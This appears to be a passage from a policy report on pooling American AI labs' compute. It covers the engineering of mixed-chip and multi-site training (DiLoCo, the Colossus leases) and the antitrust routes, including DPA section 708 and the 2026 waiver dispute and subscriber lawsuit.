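The first job is to replace the kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on a particular chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tune a kernel to the chip's memory and arithmetic units, so one written for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a TPU, and a generic replacement may be much slower. Chipmakers supply kernels for common operations, but a lab with an unusual model design often writes its own kernels and would have to rewrite them for each new chip. Tang and colleagues built a common interface with more than 300 standard operations. It let an existing PyTorch program run on four kinds of chip after a one-line change, though someone still had to supply each chip's version of every operation.

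Numerical precision causes subtler problems, because two chips can run the same calculation and get different answers. A common 16-bit format can't represent 257, so it rounds 256 + 1 down to 256. A chip that starts with 256 and adds 1 twice gets 256, while a chip that adds the two 1s first gets 258. Real chips usually add in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. To find out whether they matter, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and compared the errors with those on an Nvidia A100. The average differences ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, within their 1.5 percent limit. A 300-step test can't reveal problems that build up slowly over the many thousands of steps in a frontier run.

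The clusters also need a common way to communicate. *HetCCL* (2026) explains that a training framework can switch between the vendors' communication libraries, but a single job can't normally use two at once because they are incompatible. The vendors' systems differ mostly inside the server. Between servers they use the same type of network, RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly, so engineers can build a shared library on top of it. Making this library fast takes more work. When Tang and colleagues matched each chip to its nearest network card, transfers between different kinds of chip became 74 to 90 percent faster.

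A project that wanted to continue a rival's unfinished run, rather than start a new one, would also have to convert the run's checkpoints. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains running averages of past gradients and often a more precise copy of each weight. With common settings, a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes. The training software saves it in pieces that match how the original cluster divided the work, and another cluster would need different pieces.

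Fault recovery gets harder as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of these deliberately harsh conditions by Google researchers. A conventional run on 1.2 million chips spent 27 percent of its time on useful work. That share rose to 58 percent when the software could continue without the failed chips, and to 88 percent when the chips were also divided into eight loosely connected groups. A lab that takes over another company's cluster has to learn how those machines fail and connect their warning signals to its own recovery software.

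### Training across distant sites

A pooled effort would also have to connect data centres in different states or provinces. Training a trillion-parameter model produces a trillion gradients at each step. At 2 bytes each, they total 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and take 16 seconds to cross a link that carries 1 terabit per second. The two clusters in the earlier example needed 12 seconds for their calculations. If they then waited for the gradients to cross, each step would take 28 seconds, longer than the faster cluster would need by itself.

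Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips calculate others, and a rich company can build faster links. In 2023 Google described training its first Gemini models across several data centres, which exchanged data at every step over its own network. Rival companies' data centres are less likely to have such links between them. Exchanging 2 terabytes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would take 53 minutes. The practical alternative is to synchronise less often. A 16-second exchange of 2 terabytes once every 100 steps adds only 1.3 percent to the training time.

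DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known way to train one model across separate sites. Each site receives the same copy of the model, trains it separately for a set number of steps, and then shares the difference between its new weights and the starting ones. The software averages these differences, uses the average to make one larger update to the model, and sends the new version to every site. Averaging works here because the copies start with the same weights and have little time to drift apart, whereas it fails for rivals' finished models.

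Google's 2026 version also spreads out the traffic. It divides the model into 24 parts and sends one part per step, so each part crosses the network once every 24 steps. For the trillion-parameter example, this would cut the required link from about 1.3 terabits per second to 56 gigabits. The program that merges the updates runs on ordinary processors. It allows a short grace period for late updates, then merges whichever have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.

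Douillard and colleagues compared the method with conventional training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found about the same test scores at each size. The blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average scores of 64.1 percent for the new method and 64.4 percent for the conventional one. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than would have been possible with conventional synchronisation. Conventional synchronisation performs poorly on such slow links, so the speedup is limited evidence of how the method would compare with training at a single site.

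*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over an even slower connection. A full exchange of 2-byte gradients over its 1-gigabit network would take almost half an hour. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combined infrequent exchanges with heavy compression of the updates, and produced better models than standard DiLoCo while sending much less data.

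*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the field, notes that DiLoCo-style methods still work when each site trains on a different kind of data. Rival firms that don't want to share everything could therefore keep their private training data at their own sites, although every site would hold a copy of the shared model. The tests have been small, but the review also cites evidence that the methods improve relative to conventional training as models grow.

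Most early studies measured only how well the model predicts text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warned that few researchers had checked how these models perform after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Google's paper reports no harm at that stage, but the evidence comes from the method's developers. A frontier model may have a trillion parameters or more, around ten times as many as the largest model in these experiments. Google's simulations covered more than a million chips, but its physical experiments used only thousands.

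### Mixing chips in one run

The same loose connection between groups makes it easier to combine different chips, though the results seem to depend heavily on how the software handles late updates. In one experiment, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four groups on one generation of TPU and four on another. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of artificial variation. When the software waited for all eight groups at each exchange, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With the grace period, that rose to 100 percent, and average scores on text tests were slightly higher, at 55.3 instead of 54.4. When the software merged updates without a grace period, scores on image tests fell from about 37 to 26.

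Both groups in that experiment used Google's chips and software. The Shanghai researchers combined chips with separate software stacks, which is harder. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on up to four kinds of chip, which they identify only as A, B, C and D, and used pipeline parallelism to give each kind a different set of layers. To measure how mixing affected speed, they compared the mixed cluster's speed with the combined speed of the same chips in separate clusters of one kind.

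| Mixed cluster | Same total batch as each separate cluster | Batch enlarged in proportion to the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips of three kinds | 90% of the summed speeds | 109% |
| 1,024 chips of four kinds | 77% | 104% |

The best mixed cluster reached 116 percent of the separate clusters' summed speeds, because the separate clusters had been wasting some of their capacity. Chip D had the most arithmetic power but only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it needed slow workarounds to train such a large model. Chip A was weaker at arithmetic but had 96 gigabytes. In a mixed pipeline, chips with plenty of memory can take the early layers, which have to store more unfinished work, and leave the later layers to chips with less memory.

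Those results depended on dividing the work carefully. With two kinds of chip, dividing the layers evenly made each step 26 percent slower than with the optimised division. Batch size also matters, because a pipeline spends a smaller share of its time filling and emptying when it has more pieces of text to process. Beyond a certain batch size, however, additional text improves each update very little. The experiment is good evidence that mixed chips can run fast together, but it measured speed, and a project would also need to know how good the finished model was.

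*ETH* (2026) tested a similar method on three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B and, separately, on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, with models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each cluster used only one vendor's chips and software, so these tests are more relevant to combining old and new Huawei chips than to combining Huawei chips with Nvidia's.

A pooled project could avoid much of the incompatibility by keeping each vendor's chips in separate groups and connecting the groups with a DiLoCo-style method. Only the weight updates would have to pass between groups, through ordinary processors, and each group could use its native software for everything else. Google's researchers say that each group in their system can choose its own hardware, but their experiment mixed only TPUs. Engineers on a real project would still have to write and maintain a fast version of the model for every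 stack.

### The trouble at Colossus 1

xAI, the developer of Grok, had trouble combining chips and sites that all belonged to one company. It built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using whatever Nvidia chips it could get. The analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, later put the mix at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

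SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, wanted to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two newer sites together. Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, a Bloomberg article based on unnamed sources, that this was difficult because the newer sites were more than 10 miles away, the links between the sites were too slow, and Colossus 1's network was ageing. Colossus 1's mixture of chips made the problem worse, because the newer sites' chips, mostly Nvidia Blackwells, would have had to wait for its older ones. SpaceX didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

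Ten miles of fibre adds less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the equipment and capacity of the links must have contributed more to the delay than distance did. Tom's Hardware also reports that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and a GB200 about 2.5 times as fast. By Mirae's numbers, slowing every GB200 to the pace of an H100 would waste only about 12 percent of the cluster's computing power. If the 11 percent figure is right, most of the loss seems to have come from something other than mixed chips, such as the network, the software or a lack of work for the chips.

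SpaceX also had commercial reasons to find a tenant. It was about to sell shares to the public, and The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* inferred that Grok alone couldn't justify the cost of the site. Constantin (2026) denied in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had spare capacity, but the Bloomberg report that article relied on said SpaceX wasn't fully using the site. xAI had trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, so the site could train a large model. The case is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of joining sites than about whether a mixed cluster can train at all.

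### What SpaceX's tenants got, and when

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. Tom Brown, a co-founder, said the company would start increasing inference there within days, according to Techopedia. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, and Anthropic needed more capacity for it because a chip shortage had forced the company to limit customers' use of its Claude models. On 20 May, Brown announced that Anthropic would add GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. By 8 June, Anthropic had lifted some of its limits and the shortage at peak hours had eased, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026).

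Google signed its own lease on 5 June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, gives the number of chips in both deals. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes SpaceX's filing, which gives the schedule of Google's payments. Wccftech describes a third, smaller lease to Reflection AI, another American developer.

| Tenant | Chips | Scheduled start | Monthly fee |
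|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms as of May | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | Increasing through May and June 2026 | $1.25 billion |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs, mainly at Colossus 2 | Increasing through September 2026, with the full fee from October | $920 million |
| Reflection AI | GB300s at Colossus 2 | July 2026 | $150 million |

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic did under those terms. Alderson suspects this is because Google got newer chips, while most of Anthropic's were H100s and H200s. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reported in October that SpaceX earned most of its AI income by renting to these three companies.

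Anthropic kept adding capacity, and by November its agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither company can cancel before initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. An unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that he was willing to take the chips back but expected the opposite.

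The notice period would be a problem for a pooled project because a frontier training run can last about as long. Berg and Ho assumed a 100-day run in their estimate, and an owner who gave notice at the start of one could reclaim its chips before the end. A government project would need owners to commit their chips for longer.

Public statements link Colossus 1 to inference, and Brown didn't say in the post about Colossus 2 whether Anthropic would train models there. According to SpaceX's May share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while leasing part of the site to Anthropic. Anthropic was able to use a rival's chips within weeks of the announcement. But they were Nvidia chips, which Anthropic already knew how to use, and its known work there didn't require 220,000 of them to work together.

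### Labs that already use several kinds of chip

Anthropic has experience with a wider range of chips and software than the Colossus deal required. It built its own software layer to distribute work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune report. Google runs its own models on TPUs but now also rents a large number of Nvidia chips.

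A company that distributes work this way can train a model on one chip family, serve customers from another and run experiments on a third, so it hasn't necessarily trained one model on all of them at once. But a lab with several working software stacks has already written kernels, checked precision and learned how each kind of hardware fails. If Anthropic became the lead lab of an American project, it would probably have much less porting to do than a developer that had used only Nvidia chips. It would still need to adapt its code to the networks and security systems of its new sites.

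### The work that is easiest to pool

Inference is easy to spread across clusters with different chips and software because each answer is a separate job. A server or small group of servers holds a copy of the model, receives a question and returns text without exchanging anything with other sites. An old chip produces its own answers more slowly but doesn't delay those from other chips. The owner still has to port the model to that chip, but this is simpler for inference than for training because the software doesn't have to calculate gradients or save checkpoints.

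Data generation has the same advantage. Existing models can write and check training data at many sites, and the project can collect the results in one place without anyone having to wait for them to arrive. A trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, take up about 4 terabytes as text, as much data as two exchanges of gradients in the trillion-parameter example.

Reinforcement learning divides into two jobs. In the first, many copies of the model attempt tasks, such as fixing a piece of software, and a test or another model grades these attempts, called rollouts. In the second, a central cluster uses the graded rollouts to improve the model, then sends new weights to the sites that produce rollouts. One attempt may take minutes or hours, so a remote site can keep working while it waits for an update.

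The two jobs cannot be connected too loosely. If the remote sites use weights that are too old, the model learns from mistakes it no longer makes. Different chips can also cause trouble, because the training calculation uses the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. If the central cluster computes a slightly different probability for the same word, the calculation can treat the difference as a real change in the model. Engineers can correct for small differences, but they have to measure them on every kind of chip.

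Research experiments are also often easy to divide, since each can run entirely on one cluster. This makes a pooled project more feasible than the difficulty of joining clusters suggests. The project could reserve its largest cluster of matching chips for pre-training, the long initial run on text, and run everything else on different kinds of chips at other sites. But pre-training could then use only that cluster's share of the pooled compute, and every site that ran the project's best model would need to hold and protect a copy of its weights.

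## Does antitrust law stop American labs from joining forces?

Rival labs can train a model together without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement that also stops them from training their own models would be much harder to defend. A president who wanted such an agreement could protect the companies from most antitrust suits under a little-used section of the Defense Production Act. Without formal protection, the companies would risk suits by federal agencies, states and their own customers.

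### The rules for each form of pooling

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in a guide for AI companies. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so judges won't consider any justification for them. Judges assess most others under the rule of reason, by comparing the benefits to competition with the harm.

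The Justice Department can prosecute individuals under the Act, with prison terms of up to ten years, though it generally reserves criminal charges for clear-cut cartels. Customers and competitors can sue for three times what they lost, and state attorneys general can do the same on behalf of their residents.

Mergers come under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed that a merger was illegal because it would give one bank at least 30 percent of a concentrated market. Nobody has settled what the market for frontier AI is, but compute gives a rough idea of the shares. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 48 percent of the five leading American developers' compute. In the same case, the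 Court also refused to let benefits elsewhere in the economy excuse a merger that harmed competition, which would make it difficult to defend a merger of AI labs by arguing that it would help the United States compete with China.

Companies must report a large merger to the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it. If the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, makes a "Second Request" for documents, the companies must wait until 30 days after both have complied, which often adds many months. The agencies can end the waiting period early, so a government that wanted the merger could clear it within weeks.

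| Form of pooling | Main antitrust rule | What would cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a rival's chips | Sherman Act, rule of reason | The owner promises to stop training its own models or to turn away other tenants |
| Sharing research | Sherman Act, usually rule of reason | The firms also discuss prices or release dates |
| Joint venture | Sherman Act, and the Clayton Act if firms transfer assets to a new company | The members stop competing outside the venture |
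| Lead lab | The same as for a joint venture | The chip suppliers agree to give up their own frontier models |
| Full merger | Clayton Act and the waiting period | The merged firm's market share |
| State ownership | Very little applies to the government itself | Private contractors make agreements with one another |

A chip lease is an ordinary supply contract and rarely causes difficulty. Even an exclusive deal can survive a challenge. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), eleven people sued Microsoft over its cloud agreement with OpenAI. They claimed that Microsoft had restricted OpenAI's access to compute, which raised the price of ChatGPT subscriptions and made the service worse, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. In what appears to be the same case, a California judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's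 *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google look even safer, because SpaceX kept training Grok and remained a competitor.

If the federal government owned the chips and employed the researchers, it would face little antitrust risk because it isn't a "person" that anyone can sue under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Postal Service in 2004. The government's private suppliers wouldn't automatically share its immunity.

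### How a court might treat a pooled training run

A rule-of-reason case has three stages, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also has benefits for competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less harmful way.

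The five developers would have a fairly good defence if they trained one model together on half of their research chips and each remained free to train and sell its own models with the rest. None of them could have trained such a large model alone, and customers would gain a new product while keeping the existing ones. A plaintiff would answer that each company now had less reason to improve its own model, and that the companies had learned too much about one another's plans.

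Suppose the developers also promise not to train their own frontier models until the shared run ends. A court can allow such a restriction if the joint project reasonably needs it, and the companies would say the project needs all their chips. But a company that has handed over its chips can't train a frontier model anyway, so the promise would mainly restrain a company that had found more chips elsewhere. That makes the promise look like a limit on output. If the shared run never took place, or was too small to matter, a judge might decide that the promise was the real purpose of the deal and treat it as illegal per se.

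The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against American carmakers in 1969, alleging that they were using a joint research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install them. The companies settled the same year and accepted limits on their cooperation. Joint research can therefore be a lawful way to speed up development, but it can be unlawful if companies use it to avoid competing to be first.

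The companies would also have to decide how to sell the finished model. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that two oil companies' joint venture could set a single price for its own petrol without this counting as price fixing. A jointly owned AI company could probably do the same. If each member kept a copy of the weights and sold access separately, an agreement between them on price would be ordinary price fixing.

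National security would be a weak defence on its own. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views, thinks the case may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. The companies could still argue that pooling benefited customers by producing a better model, but they would have more trouble arguing that the United States needed one project because five competing ones would lose to China.

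Informal encouragement from the government wouldn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had approved of their scheme. The Court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, a phone call from the president or a voluntary agreement like the White House accord wouldn't protect companies that pooled their chips. They would need a legal route that Congress or the agencies had created.

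### Notifying the government of a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the quickest legal route to joining forces. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses instead of three times as much.

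The companies need no approval for the venture and can start work as soon as they sign. They have 90 days to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who the members are and what the venture is for. One of the agencies then publishes a notice, and the limit on damages takes effect on publication or 30 days after the filing, whichever comes first.

If a court found that pooling had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month for a year, filing the notification would have reduced the damages the companies owed from $1.8 billion to $600 million. But the Act does not stop federal agencies, states or private plaintiffs from suing, and a judge can still order the companies to stop pooling.

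The Act also excludes some terms that a government would probably want. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' other research or require them to share developments from outside the venture, except where this is necessary to protect confidential information. A promise to stop separate training runs would count as restricting other research, and an obligation to hand over existing model weights might count as sharing outside developments. The Act is therefore much better suited to a joint venture that trains a new model from scratch than to a lead lab that takes over its rivals' chips and weights.

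### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies can also describe their plan to the Justice Department before they start and ask whether it would sue. Its answer is called a business review letter. Under a procedure dating from 1992, the department tries to answer questions about joint ventures within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents it needs. It can answer much faster in an emergency. On 24 March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days, and the department issued the first of these letters, to a group of medical suppliers, on 4 April.

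A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions, which a later administration could change. It doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, though Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that courts may still find the agencies' guidance persuasive when someone else sues. The letter would also cover only the conduct described in the request, so if the companies later added a ban on separate training runs, they would need to ask again.

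### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to what a pooled national project would need. It covers agreements among competitors and gives the companies a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law. The protection begins while they are still negotiating. Congress made this section permanent, but it has to renew most of the Act's other powers every few years.

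The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The official in charge of the project must then consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching the companies, and get the attorney general's approval. The official must announce each meeting to develop the agreement at least seven days in advance, though the government can close meetings on secret subjects to the public. Once the agreement is drafted, the official certifies that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

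The two notice periods add up to 17 days if they run one after the other, but drafting the agreement takes longer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency announced the first meeting for its pandemic supply agreement on 12 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August, 97 days later. AI companies would have to settle harder questions, such as whose chips to use and who would own the model, but the government would deal with far fewer companies.

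The Trump administration has already used section 708 for another industry. In May 2025 the president told the energy secretary to seek voluntary agreements among nuclear energy companies, and in August the Energy Department invited companies to join a nuclear fuel consortium.

To use the defence, a company has to prove that its conduct fell within the approved agreement, and the government must actively supervise the work. An agreement lasts no more than five years unless the government renews it, which is long enough for several training runs but awkward for a permanent merger. The section also provides a defence against some claims for breach of contract during an emergency, which could help a cloud company that took chips away from its customers. It offers no protection from environmental, privacy or copyright claims.

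A court might also have to decide whether a training run fits the section's purpose, which is to prepare for defence needs and expand productive capacity and supply. Nobody has tested this for a frontier model. The government would have a reasonable case if the model was for military or intelligence use, and a weaker one if it was mainly a commercial product.

### A new law

Congress could remove the remaining doubts by exempting a single project from antitrust law. There is no minimum delay, and Congress can move quickly when both parties' leaders are frightened enough. In 2008 it passed the bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal. An exemption can also end a lawsuit that has already begun. In 2002 a group of young doctors sued the organisations behind the system that matches medical graduates with hospitals, claiming that it kept their pay low. The case failed after Congress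 exempted the system in 2004.

The exemption could also override state antitrust law, provided Congress says so clearly. But AI companies have many opponents in both parties, and most of them would oppose a law that excused a handful of these companies from competing.

| Route | Shortest likely delay | Protection | Who could still bring an antitrust case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA notification | None before work starts; up to 30 days after filing for the limit on damages | Rule of reason and no triple damages | Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
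| Business review letter | A week or two in an emergency; normally 60–90 days after the documents are complete | A statement that the Justice Department doesn't intend to sue | The FTC, states, private plaintiffs and, if it changes its mind, the department |
| DPA section 708 | 17 days of notice periods; about three months in the pandemic case | A defence under federal and state antitrust law | Anyone who can show that the companies went beyond the agreement |
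| New statute | However long Congress takes | Whatever Congress chooses | Whoever the statute leaves free to sue |

### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

The companies' legal position became a public issue on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay that called for slower gains in capability. He wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety checks that a model must pass before its developer went further. Holland & Knight note that he also suggested limits on the compute used in a training run and on using AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that the government might have to waive antitrust restrictions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

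OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the companies could start work without an exemption. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at an event on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, The Indian Express reported. He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy. Aidan Gomez, the co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, similarly complained about large companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

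The Justice Department was friendlier but no more willing to offer an exemption. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general in charge of its antitrust division, said two days later that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to update the statement for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, also thought legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption.

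The companies kept trying, and by 7 October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already let them do more joint safety work than the debate suggested.

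The labs had little written guidance to rely on. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* says these included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would normally leave alone. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. Ferguson complained at the time that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*. In mid-November most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors were still asking for guidance on AI, and one wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters.

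The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls, which does not obviously help rivals that want to share chips.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and asked to represent other subscribers across the country. Their main evidence was that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs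 trace the plan to July, when the leading labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

The plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement and that they lost something, and both are difficult. Several executives praising the same essay may not be enough evidence of an agreement. On the question of loss, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers may similarly struggle to prove how good Claude or Gemini would have been without the alleged agreement.

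SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the others and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate it. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies agreed to slow down or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

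Antitrust law treats joint requests to the government differently from private agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies seeking regulation from Congress or the White House. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits, even when the lobbyists want a law that would reduce competition. The labs could therefore ask Washington together for a pooled project, as long as they waited for legal protection before carrying it out.

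A separate lawsuit could affect pooling more directly, although it doesn't rest on antitrust law. Four nonprofit groups filed it in a California state court in November. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups want a judge to stop five companies, including Meta, from developing or deploying new models, on the grounds that they endanger the public. An order that broad could block a pooled training run by the same companies even if they had an antitrust exemption.

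### Slowing down together and building together

The dispute is useful evidence of how officials view cooperation between AI companies, but a government-backed training run would differ in several ways from what Amodei proposed. A pooled run would aim to make something new, so the companies could cite a benefit to customers at the start of a case. Section 708 also fits an effort to expand supply for national defence much better than it fits an agreement to restrict supply.

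Who asked for the project would also matter. Ferguson was reacting to companies that wanted favours from Washington. If the president wanted a pooled project, the companies would be responding to a government request, and the FTC would have no veto under section 708. The attorney general, whom the president appoints, would have to approve the agreement.

In other respects, a pooled project would be more worrying than a slowdown. Amodei's plan would leave several companies selling different models, while a project that took most of their chips could leave customers with one. Ferguson's fear that incumbents want protection from newcomers applies at least as strongly to a government project that includes all the largest incumbents. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quoted Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, as saying in March 2026,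 before the dispute, that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI giant but also wanted companies to follow the rules on collaboration. These officials would have to change their positions to support a single project.

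### What a willing government can't control

The main argument that antitrust is a real barrier is that state attorneys general don't work for the president. They can sue to stop a merger on their own authority, as The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* explains, and they have recently disagreed with federal officials in several prominent cases. Twelve states challenged Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026 after the Justice Department declined to. In 1988 California sued to undo a supermarket merger the day after the FTC gave its final approval, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that a state could ask a judge to break up the merged company. California has also passed its own ban on monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027 and could apply to a merged lab.

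The federal government also cannot end a lawsuit simply by telling the court that a project matters to national security. In June the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss a Clean Air Act case against xAI over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, arguing that the data centre supported national security work. The judge refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and the case is going ahead. A pollution case is weak evidence of how an antitrust case would end, but this one shows that private plaintiffs can continue a case over the government's objections.

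But a lawsuit may come too late to stop a training run that lasts a few months. Two months after the AI subscribers sued, the court was still deciding whether one defendant belonged in the case. In the government's case against Google over advertising technology, the judge found a violation in April 2025 and took until September 2026 to choose a remedy, which didn't include a breakup. The twelve states settled with Paramount without forcing it to sell anything. A plaintiff would need an early injunction to stop a pooled run in time, and a judge might hesitate to grant one if the administration said national defence was at stake.

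The companies' lawyers would still worry about damages, because private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue and a different president might be in office by then. That gives a company good reason to refuse an informal request and insist on section 708 or a new law. With either of those, antitrust would probably delay a project that everyone wanted by a few months at most. Section 708 agreements are voluntary, however, so they wouldn't help if the companies refused to sign.

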